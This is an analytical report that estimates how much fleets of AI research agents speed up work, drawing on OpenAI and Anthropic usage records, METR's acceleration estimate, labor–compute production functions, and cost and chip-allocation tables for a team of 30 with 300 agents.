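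The lack of comparisons with smaller fleets matters even more here than the lack of reported failures. Naam objects that OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes doesn't show what the added agents contributed. The same objection applies to Sumner's 64 agents and the 936 in the laboratories. OpenAI's mouse-cell study compares its fleet only with a single agent, so it doesn't test the fleet sizes a modest actor could afford.

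People also have to read what the fleet writes. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic and a standing instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and estimate that checking everything would take them months. The 936 studies came out at 78 a week. If a specialist needs a day for each, keeping up would take about 16 people working full time, half of a good human team.

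### Breadth or a better model

The runs seem to have needed different things. Running many agents at once clearly helped with Bun and the mouse cells, where the work split into more than a thousand parts that single agents could handle in parallel. On such work, a fleet of a few hundred agents gets nearly the same results as a huge one, a few hours or days later.

Results on the Erdős problems depended mostly on the model. Under the same limits, four models solved none and Astra solved two. Every attempt succeeded on two of Astra's five problems, so those solutions didn't depend on luck. Ten or a hundred attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol might have produced a solution, but Epoch AI didn't report trying that. This puts an actor limited to open models at a disadvantage, because those models lag by half a year or more, which can be the difference between solving no problems and solving some.

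OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had both, and outsiders cannot separate their effects. Some evidence suggests that so many agents were not essential. Alpöge and Buckmaster worked on such problems for about a year with Claude and Codex, and they had their forced Euler result by mid-August, before OpenAI's effort began. On November 20 they posted a claim that Navier–Stokes breaks down even with no outside force, which is the harder and better-known question. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the Lean code states the real problem, and a numerical certificate that the proof depends on was still missing. If the claim holds, two experts who choose the approach may be able to replace a great many agents, though most groups could not match these two.

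Adamczewski and Bloom would like someone to measure how the number of solved Erdős problems grows with the budget per attempt and the number of attempts. A proper test would be affordable. Making 300 attempts on each of ten unsolved problems, at $300 per attempt, would cost $900,000, less than the outside estimate of what the Navier–Stokes run would have cost a customer.

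## Records of agent use and output inside companies

The Navier–Stokes and mouse-cell runs were special projects. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also published records of their own staff's everyday use of agents, covering whole research departments and all kinds of tasks, including open-ended research. The companies collected nearly all of the figures themselves and chose which ones to publish. The figures also come from ordinary work, in which the models, chips and staff changed at the same time as the number of agents.

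### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI reported on its research department in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and updated that report in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Both reports value agent use at API prices, the prices outside customers pay for the same tokens. The October running time comes from a Russian summary of the update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

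| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use per day, median researcher | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Agent use per day, 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | 5.7 |

OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Until June, agents ran for less total time than these researchers worked. By mid-August, agents ran for 24.8 hours per eight-hour human workday, according to a calculation in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. That is equivalent to about one agent per person running around the clock.

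A modest fleet of 300 agents on a team of 30 would provide 30 agent-workdays for each human workday, nearly ten times OpenAI's ratio in August and five times its ratio in October. Some OpenAI staff work with ten agents each for part of the day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of staff ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. The September report counts subagents in such figures and uses each person's daily peak, so average numbers are lower.

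Thirty people who each used agents as much as OpenAI's median researcher would spend $72,000 a day at API prices. The 12 chips that could run 300 copies of an open model cost about $760 a day by the earlier estimate. OpenAI's own costs are probably well below its list prices, but an outside actor who wants a laboratory's best model has to pay close to list price.

### How often people have to step in

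Over the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, in the same data, agents completed tasks of under 15 minutes without help only 86% of the time, and their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes.

Agents improved quickly on longer tasks. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share they completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those of four to eight hours. The length of task that agents complete reliably has grown much less. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the length that agents complete with 80% success at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favor for ambiguous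 tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the 16 minutes is not strictly comparable with the earlier figure of 15.

The success rate also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing the software that serves models to users. An automated classifier judged which tasks succeeded, and the September figures leave out sessions whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so the rates don't measure the models alone.

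At these rates, a modest fleet produces a lot of work to check. If 300 agents each attempt two of the two-to-four-hour tasks a day and succeed 46% of the time, they return 276 good results and 324 bad ones. A team of 30 would have to sort 20 results per person, which leaves 24 minutes per result in an eight-hour day with no other work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Automatic tests would remove most of this burden on a scored problem, but much of a research department's work has no such test.

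People also still choose the direction of research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August. According to the Russian summary, researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some in pre-training, where a model first learns from large amounts of text, said they had developed ideas with Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones.

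Agents save time most clearly on practical problems. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. A small research group may gain more from this kind of help than OpenAI does, because it often has no support team to ask.

### From 124 times the tokens to 1.6 times the experiments

OpenAI also counts experiments. The number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Naam compares this with the growth in agent use. By his figures, each researcher's token use grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each one ran grew only 1.6-fold. If the number of experiments follows a power law in tokens, the exponent x is

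1.6 = 124^x, so x = ln 1.6 / ln 124 = 0.47 / 4.82 ≈ 0.1

With this exponent, doubling the tokens adds about 7% to the number of experiments. If the same exponent applied to agents, a fleet of 300,000 would run only about twice as many experiments as a fleet of 300. An exponent this low would narrow the gap between a modest fleet and a huge one, but it would also limit what either adds to a team.

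But the figure of 124 measures growth in tokens rather than agents, so it is not a clean estimate of λ. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* ties the figure to the typical research employee's output since December. That employee hardly used agents in December, so the growth starts from almost nothing. The figure also leaves out the full day's research the employee was already doing by hand. Tokens also rise when each agent thinks longer or writes more, even if the number of agents stays the same.

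Working time is a better measure of what went into the research. OpenAI's November figures give an earlier ratio of 0.5 agent-workdays per researcher, and the ratio in August was 3.1. Counting each person as one more workday, the total rose from 1.5 to 4.1. The exponent then depends on the choice of input:

| Measure of input | Growth | Exponent for 1.6 times the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the typical employee | 124 times | 0.10 |
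| Agents' running time | 6.2 times | 0.26 |
| People's and agents' time together | 2.7 times | 0.47 |

The last row counts an agent's hour as equal to a person's and assumes that the 0.5 describes the start of the period. If agents did no work at first, total time grew by a factor of 4.1 and the exponent is 0.33. The records therefore fit anything from Naam's very weak returns to values close to the λ of about 0.4 from the robot experiments. The two counts also cover different people, since the token figure describes the typical research employee and the experiment figure describes only those who run experiments.

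The number of experiments also doesn't directly measure research progress. The exponent understates agents' value if they make each experiment more useful by watching training runs, finding bugs or analyzing results, and overstates it if they make it easy to launch experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these numbers do, because the tasks that agents do worst will take up a growing share of people's time.

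OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly, which may explain some or all of the extra experiments. But if a chip shortage limited the number of experiments, more agents could not have raised it much, and the low exponent is weak evidence about what agents can do.

### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. It also published an index of how much of its AI research and development is automated, using ratings from its own models. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Naam adds that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks and completed none autonomously.

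Claude can lead a quarter of the work without making research much faster. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did the 26% it leads instantly and the rest went at the old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast. It would be faster still if Claude also helped with the rest. Anthropic said in September that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. One reason, according to its June essay *When AI builds itself*, is that Claude could already match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing goals.

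A much larger estimate comes from the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much as before, and METR (2026) worked out what this could mean for a researcher's productivity. In the simplest version, productivity is the product of each activity's output raised to the share of time it used to take. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then

productivity gain = 8^0.5 = 2.83

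METR also tried formulas in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and these gave productivity gains of 2.3 to 2.7 times. It warns that the eightfold increase in code probably overstates the gain, because agents write longer programs for the same purpose and people now ask for code that is barely worth having. If AI code is twice as long as it needs to be, the real increase is fourfold and the productivity gain is twofold.

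### METR's review of Anthropic

In October, Naam called newly released Anthropic data a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers did not arrange but can study as if they had. A company that greatly increases its use of agents within months provides one if outsiders can also see how fast its models improve. METR could see this from August 12 to October 29 and published its findings on November 5.

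METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, from Noahpinion, quotes METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration came from AI. On that guess, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is the best estimate so far of how much agents speed up a whole line of research, but it comes from a company with tens of thousands of agents.

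Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains in informal polls, where users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. If people finish their own tasks 12 times as fast but still wait for training runs and colleagues' reviews, a companywide factor of 1.7 is quite possible.

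The estimated speedup has grown over a few weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. The later documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Greenblatt, who expected a tenfold or greater speedup for the imaginary AutomatedCorp, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

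There are good reasons to doubt the number. METR notes that the index consists of easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Its wider range for the speedup is 1.3 to 3. Naam thinks Anthropic's public record partly reflects a company catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the findings harder to check but defends the cuts, saying the details would help others go faster. He also says it's hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

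OpenAI's records suggest a smaller change. Its models gained 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index from August 2025, while Epoch AI measured 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. That is 1.17 times as fast. Even this may overstate the difference, because OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version than on the original.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines improvements to algorithms in public records, which people outside the laboratories can check. These include the NanoGPT contest and a similar one for image recognition. Both contests already contain contributions from AI, but neither shows a clear change in pace. METR finds this puzzling, since researchers reported in January that a simple agent had improved the best known result on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. Small groups with agents would be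 expected to make a visible difference in public contests, so the lack of one by August is mild evidence against a large speedup from fleets of the size they can afford. The newest models may have changed the pace since then.

### More code than finished software

A July 2026 report by He and colleagues covered 802 developers at a software company that required its staff to use AI. The developers' merged work, meaning changes accepted into the company's shared code, doubled. This is better evidence than most because AI use was required, so the gain can't come only from enthusiastic developers choosing to use the tools.

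Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Turning 2.8 times the activity into 1.3 times the releases corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25. An increase in an early step shrinks as the work passes through later ones, which include deciding what to build, reviewing it and persuading people to use it.

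Spending on tokens shows a similar loss. In *How Much More Software Do We Really Need?*, Smith cites combined data from the startup EntelligenceAI on more than 2,000 companies, where 18% of token spending led to products that reached users. He regards this as normal for a new technology that people are still trying out. The figure doesn't measure how much of the other 82% paid for useful experiments, and in research a failed attempt can be worth its cost.

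Software releases are an imperfect stand-in for research results, because a research group doesn't need customers and a training method that works is useful even if only one group uses it. But research has the same bottleneck, since somebody has to decide which of the agents' results to trust and build on. The Decoder reports that human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

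### Agents per person

These records come from companies with far more agents than a modest actor has, but the number of agents per person is easier to compare. Suppose that each person has r agent-workdays of help per workday and that an agent-workday is worth a fraction v of a human one. A team of N people then has the output of N × (1 + v × r) people, and under a power law the speedup compared with the same team without agents is

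speedup = (N × (1 + v × r))^λ / N^λ = (1 + v × r)^λ

Agents could speed up a small team by about the same factor as a large company if both have the same number of agents per person. If 3,000 people at Anthropic shared its 30,000 agents, each would have ten, the same as in a team of 30 with 300 agents. The small team would still progress more slowly than the company. The speedups would match only if both used equally good models and had enough chips for experiments, and a small team will often fall behind on both.

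A survey of 101 OpenAI staff gives a rough value for v. Asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median respondent said 40% of the team's headcount. So 60% of the people with agents would be worth as much as the full team without them. At October's 5.7 agent-workdays per person,

0.6 × (1 + 5.7 × v) = 1, so v ≈ 0.12

An agent's workday is thus worth about an eighth of a person's, well above the thirtieth at which 300 agents would equal a team of 30. With r = 30, the fleet adds the equivalent of 3.5 colleagues for each person, and with λ = 0.4 the team becomes 1.8 times as fast. This estimate is probably too high, since the value of an agent-workday surely falls as each person directs more agents. It also rests on guesses by people who like their tools, and losing colleagues for three months may seem less harmful than losing them for three years.

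The records contain little about teams with higher ratios of agents to people. If each person directs 16 agents, as the most active tenth of OpenAI's researchers do at their busiest, 300 agents need 19 people. At four agents each, they need 75 people. A group with 300 agents and five researchers would have 60 agents per person. It would have to rely on automatic tests for most of the checking or leave many results unread.

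## Computing power for experiments as the limit

A team with enough people to check its agents' work may still lack the chips to test the agents' ideas. To find out whether a new training method works, an agent has to train a model with it, which occupies chips for minutes, days or months. Running the agents also takes chips, so if the number of chips is fixed, adding agents leaves less compute for experiments in total and a smaller share for each agent.

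Running 300 agents takes only 12 chips, at 25 agents per chip. If each agent has one chip for its experiments, like the workers in the Kaggle test, the experiments take another 300. Leading companies also use most of their research computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

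### A formula for labor and compute

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of research, K is experiment compute, L is research labor, and α is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor and compute replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps the pace of research however much labor a company adds, but there is no cap when σ is 1 or more.

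Take σ = 0.5 and equal weights. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If compute (K) stays at 1 and labor (L) starts at 1, ten times the labor gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times the output, and unlimited labor gives only twice the output. This is Amdahl's law with compute's weight of 50% as the serial share. A team of 30 that adds 300 agents multiplies its labor by 11 and works 1.83 times as fast, which is 83% of the largest possible gain. Another 299,700 agents could add at most the remaining 17%.

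With an elasticity above 1, more agents keep paying:

| Elasticity σ | 300 agents added to a team of 30 | 300,000 agents added | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time | 1 time | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.5 times | 5.3 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 2.9 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.3 times | 100 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 5.0 times | about 3,200 times | no limit |

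For elasticities of 0.5 or more, the modest fleet's speedup is between 1.8 and 5.0, while the huge fleet's is between 2 and about 3,200. The dispute over compute is therefore mostly about huge fleets. The table counts each agent as one researcher and leaves out duplicated work. If total research effort is raised to the power λ = 0.4 to account for duplication, the modest fleet's range falls to between 1.3 and 1.9.

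Equal weights are also an assumption. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use the rule that in a competitive market an input's weight equals its share of spending. They guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of a leading laboratory's research spending, and settle on two-thirds. This weight lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.5 from 2 to 1.5, and the speedup from 300 agents at σ = 1 from 3.3 to 2.2. A group with idle chips would gain more than the table shows, because it is held back by a lack of labor.

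### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If a company responds by buying much more compute per employee, compute and labor replace each other easily. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

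Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, depend on how one counts compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, and at −0.10 when they counted the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor adds nothing without extra large experiments. The results differ because the largest models grew so fast that each experiment near their size became more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. For the team of 30 with 300 agents, the first estimate implies a fivefold speedup and the second implies no speedup.

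Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year, based on a 2024 press report about OpenAI. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed. It also fits poorly with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, though the two figures may define research compute differently. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and the formula treats all labor alike, so it can't show what faster or more able researchers would add. The data also end before companies had agents that could do much research.

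Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and six colleagues call these findings "inconclusive". They propose that laboratories give teams random amounts of labor and compute and measure the results. Using agents as the labor would make the test cheaper. Laboratories could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would cost even less.

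Forecasts rely on assumptions about how well labor can substitute for experiment compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets the elasticity of substitution to exactly 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) grants that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labor but leaves it out of the model. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from estimates for other industries, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87 and imply ceilings on the speedup of roughly 2 to 100 times. Its author considers a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research and puts the elasticity between 0.83 and 1.

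One of the note's arguments is that the studies of other industries cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas a huge fleet would raise it by several orders of magnitude. That objection matters less for a modest fleet, which raises a team's labor elevenfold at most. Another argument is that long-run estimates of the elasticity are higher than short-run ones because companies need time to reorganize around a new mix of inputs.

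### What a better model adds

Cunningham and colleagues also use an approach that does not need the elasticity between labor and compute. They ask how much research effort rises when the AI model improves, as measured by Epoch AI's capability index. They estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra index point raised research effort by at least 15%.

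The 15% comes from how much algorithmic efficiency raises the index. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index, so adding one point takes about 15% (1/6.5) more efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more effort.

The actual gain seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. They also think the gain per point has been rising. In an unpolished note for METR (2026), two of them write that they don't find the evidence for any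 single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

At 9% per point, an 8-point lag like the one Epoch AI measured for open models in May halves productivity. A small actor using open models would then lose about as much from the lag as the team in the example gains from adding 300 agents at σ = 0.5. This probably overstates the loss, because it relies on the same fourfold gain.

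### Five researchers and 900 times the labor

In March 2024 Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a hypothetical company where AI does all the research. Each employee has 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, which makes 900 times the labor. The copies run on extra chips, so they don't use compute meant for experiments, and the company's compute keeps growing at the usual rate.

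The researchers expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of 2 to 20, but stressed that they were very unsure. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for chips, so much more labor would not speed things up enormously. Another expected the easy gains to run out, after which further improvements would need more compute. A more optimistic researcher thought that a new paradigm, comparable to the transformer (the design behind today's language models), would probably arrive within three to ten years, and that abundant labor would greatly speed up the exploratory work.

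The production function with equal weights fits these guesses if σ is between 0.5 and 0.93. Adding 300 agents to a team of 30 then gives a speedup of 1.8 to 3.2. The conversion is rough because it counts one copy that thinks at 30 times normal speed as 30 ordinary copies.

The interviewers chose these five people through their own contacts, so the sample is probably biased as well as small, and Forethought thinks they expect faster progress than most researchers do. They also answered before anyone had used research agents on a large scale. But their reasons apply to today's fleets, and there is now some evidence on each reason.

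### Ways to learn more from the same chips

The most obvious way around limited computing power is to run smaller experiments. Companies already try most ideas in small runs, and the interviewed researchers said writing the code for these runs usually takes longer than running them. Agents that write code quickly would therefore allow many more small tests. But small tests may not predict what happens in large models. One researcher noted that training on human ratings of a model's answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2.

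Cunningham and colleagues cite stronger evidence for this doubt. According to an analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms for the first stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Over three years, that amounts to 3.4-fold for small models and 16-fold for large ones, so a group that trains only small models would miss most of the progress. Agents have had mixed results. The changes that Karpathy's agent found also sped up a larger model, but a method from Anthropic's nine agents brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

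Experiments also need less computing power as algorithms improve. Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion cites an OpenAI finding that training an image recognition system to a fixed standard took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, the computing power required halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks responds to the earlier objection that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. It argues that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but it doesn't rule out that more large experiments would have sped up progress.

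Agents could also reduce the number of experiments wasted on bugs, though the interviewed researchers disagreed about how much this would save. One thought it would save a lot if experiments that answer misguided questions also count as bugs. Coding errors waste little time in the largest runs, because companies test the code at small scale first, but they are common in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. The empty office hours at OpenAI suggest that current agents can help with these errors. Agents also make their own mistakes, such as canceling training jobs that were running properly.

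Choosing better experiments could matter most. One interviewee thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so better choices would help a lot. Another thought that good researchers already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Forethought's note mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times.

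Agents have begun to do well on choices of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's own comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended questions, the agents chose data and experiments that experts found hard to justify. This remedy also depends on the model's ability, and running more copies that make similar choices adds little, so a modest fleet of open models would benefit less than a laboratory with a stronger model.

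Some research barely needs training runs. The interviewed researchers mentioned writing better prompts, building better software around a model, and fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a little extra training. One said that a lack of talent limits fine-tuning more than a lack of chips does, which makes fine-tuning well suited to a fleet of agents.

### The cost of 300 agents for a year

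At the $22 per agent-hour that Anthropic's nine agents cost, 300 agents running all year cost about $58 million, but the price depends heavily on the model and on how much training the agents do:

| Setup | Cost per agent-hour | 300 agents for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's nine agents, tokens and training included | $22.00 | $58 million |
| Anthropic's later study at $4, plus one chip per agent at $2.65 | $6.65 | $17 million |
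| Open model on 12 chips, plus one chip per agent | $2.76 | $7 million |

The $2.65 is a large owner's cost, so a small actor that rents chips would pay more. In the last row, experiments take 300 of the 312 chips and 96% of the money. An actor that runs an open model on its own hardware should therefore think of its fleet as a way to use experiment chips, since the agents cost little in comparison.

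The same money could also hire people. At $150 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, a researcher costs $300,000, so $58 million would pay for about 190 researchers and $7 million for 24. Those researchers would need chips too, which makes the comparison somewhat more favorable to the agents. Still, the most expensive setup has to outdo a staff several times larger than the team of 30, and the cheapest a group of about that size.

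### Dividing 100 chips

An actor with a fixed stock of chips has to decide how many of them should run agents. Suppose a team of 30 has 100 GB300s, runs an open model at 25 agents per chip, and counts each agent as one researcher. With n agents, experiment compute and labor are, relative to the start,

K = 1 − n/2,500 and L = 1 + n/30

The next table puts these into the production function with equal weights:

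| Agents | Chips running agents | Chips for experiments | Speedup, σ = 0.5 | Speedup, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 1.2 | 98.8 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 4 | 96 | 1.57 | 2.0 |
| 220 | 8.8 | 91.2 | 1.64 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 12 | 88 | 1.63 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 1.18 | 4.5 |

With σ = 0.5, output peaks at about 220 agents and then falls, because the experiments each further agent displaces are worth more than the labor it adds. Beyond about 1,235 agents, the team would be slower than with no agents. With σ = 1, output keeps rising until about 1,235 agents, when half the chips run agents. A rule of one experiment chip per agent gives 96 agents and comes within 5% of the best result at σ = 0.5.

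If an agent running around the clock is worth only a third of a researcher, roughly what the survey of OpenAI's staff implied, the peak speedup at σ = 0.5 drops to 1.5 and occurs at a larger fleet of about 320 agents. The peak also moves to a larger fleet if a chip serves 57.5 agents, as Artificial Analysis measured. At σ = 0.5, a modest fleet therefore remains about the right size for 100 chips under different assumptions.

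Once the team has its 220 agents, adding chips speeds up its work far more than adding agents. With 10% more experiment compute, the team works about 9% faster, while 10% more agents would make it only 1% faster, even if they ran on somebody else's chips.

Laboratories seem to have started by giving agents a very small share of their research compute. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figure for that share, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, OpenAI's must have been at most 1% at the start of that period.

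### Research that needs few experiments

The right fleet size also depends on how long each test occupies a chip. Suppose an agent repeatedly prepares a test and then waits for the result. The next table shows how many such agents 100 chips can keep busy, after setting aside the chips that run the agents. The times are illustrative, but half an hour is the length of the training runs in Anthropic's later study, and nine hours is the length of the longest runs in the Kaggle test.

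| Kind of research | Preparing a test | Chip time per test | Agents that 100 chips keep busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | continuous | none | 2,500 |
| Code optimization | 10 minutes | 1 minute on one chip | about 760 |
| Short training runs | 30 minutes | 30 minutes on one chip | about 185 |
| Long training runs | 1 hour | 9 hours on one chip | about 105 |
| Large training runs | 8 hours | 1 day on all 100 chips | 1 |

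Agents beyond these numbers wait to run experiments. They could use the time to plan, but they also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. With nine-hour runs, going from 105 agents to 300 cuts the number of experiments by 8%, and going to 1,000 cuts it by more than a third.

Mathematics is the extreme case of research that needs little computing power for experiments, because software such as Lean checks a proof without training anything. The agents' ability then limits the fleet more than chips do, as the Erdős problems showed. Code optimization can also make large gains with cheap tests. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements in the NanoGPT contest made training 33 times as fast, and most of the human work went into ideas that failed. A run of 86 seconds on eight chips costs about 50 cents at SemiAnalysis' price, so agents can test many ideas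 that fail, although detecting a 1% gain takes repeated runs.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little computing power, as in making models run faster or getting more out of finished ones, and less in designing new model architectures. They also warn that the problems that are easy to check may have limited room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its potential speed, agents can at most double its speed. If that program accounts for half of a training run's time, doubling its speed makes the whole run only 1.33 times as fast. Progress may then speed up only until the agents have improved the parts they can test with little computing power.

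Efficiency work also frees chips for a small actor, and the gain is largest when agents make the experiments themselves more efficient. With 300 agents on 100 chips, doubling the speed of serving the model to the agents frees six chips. Making the training runs 11% faster, as Karpathy's agent did, is equivalent to adding almost ten chips. Every later experiment benefits from the speedup, and the team can keep making such improvements until the easy ones run out.

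An actor with a hundred chips cannot do large training runs, however many agents it has. Those chips supply 72,000 chip-hours in a month, while a single month-long run on 10,000 chips uses 7.2 million. The agents can still look for promising methods on small models, but someone with a hundred times as many chips has to test whether those methods work on large ones.
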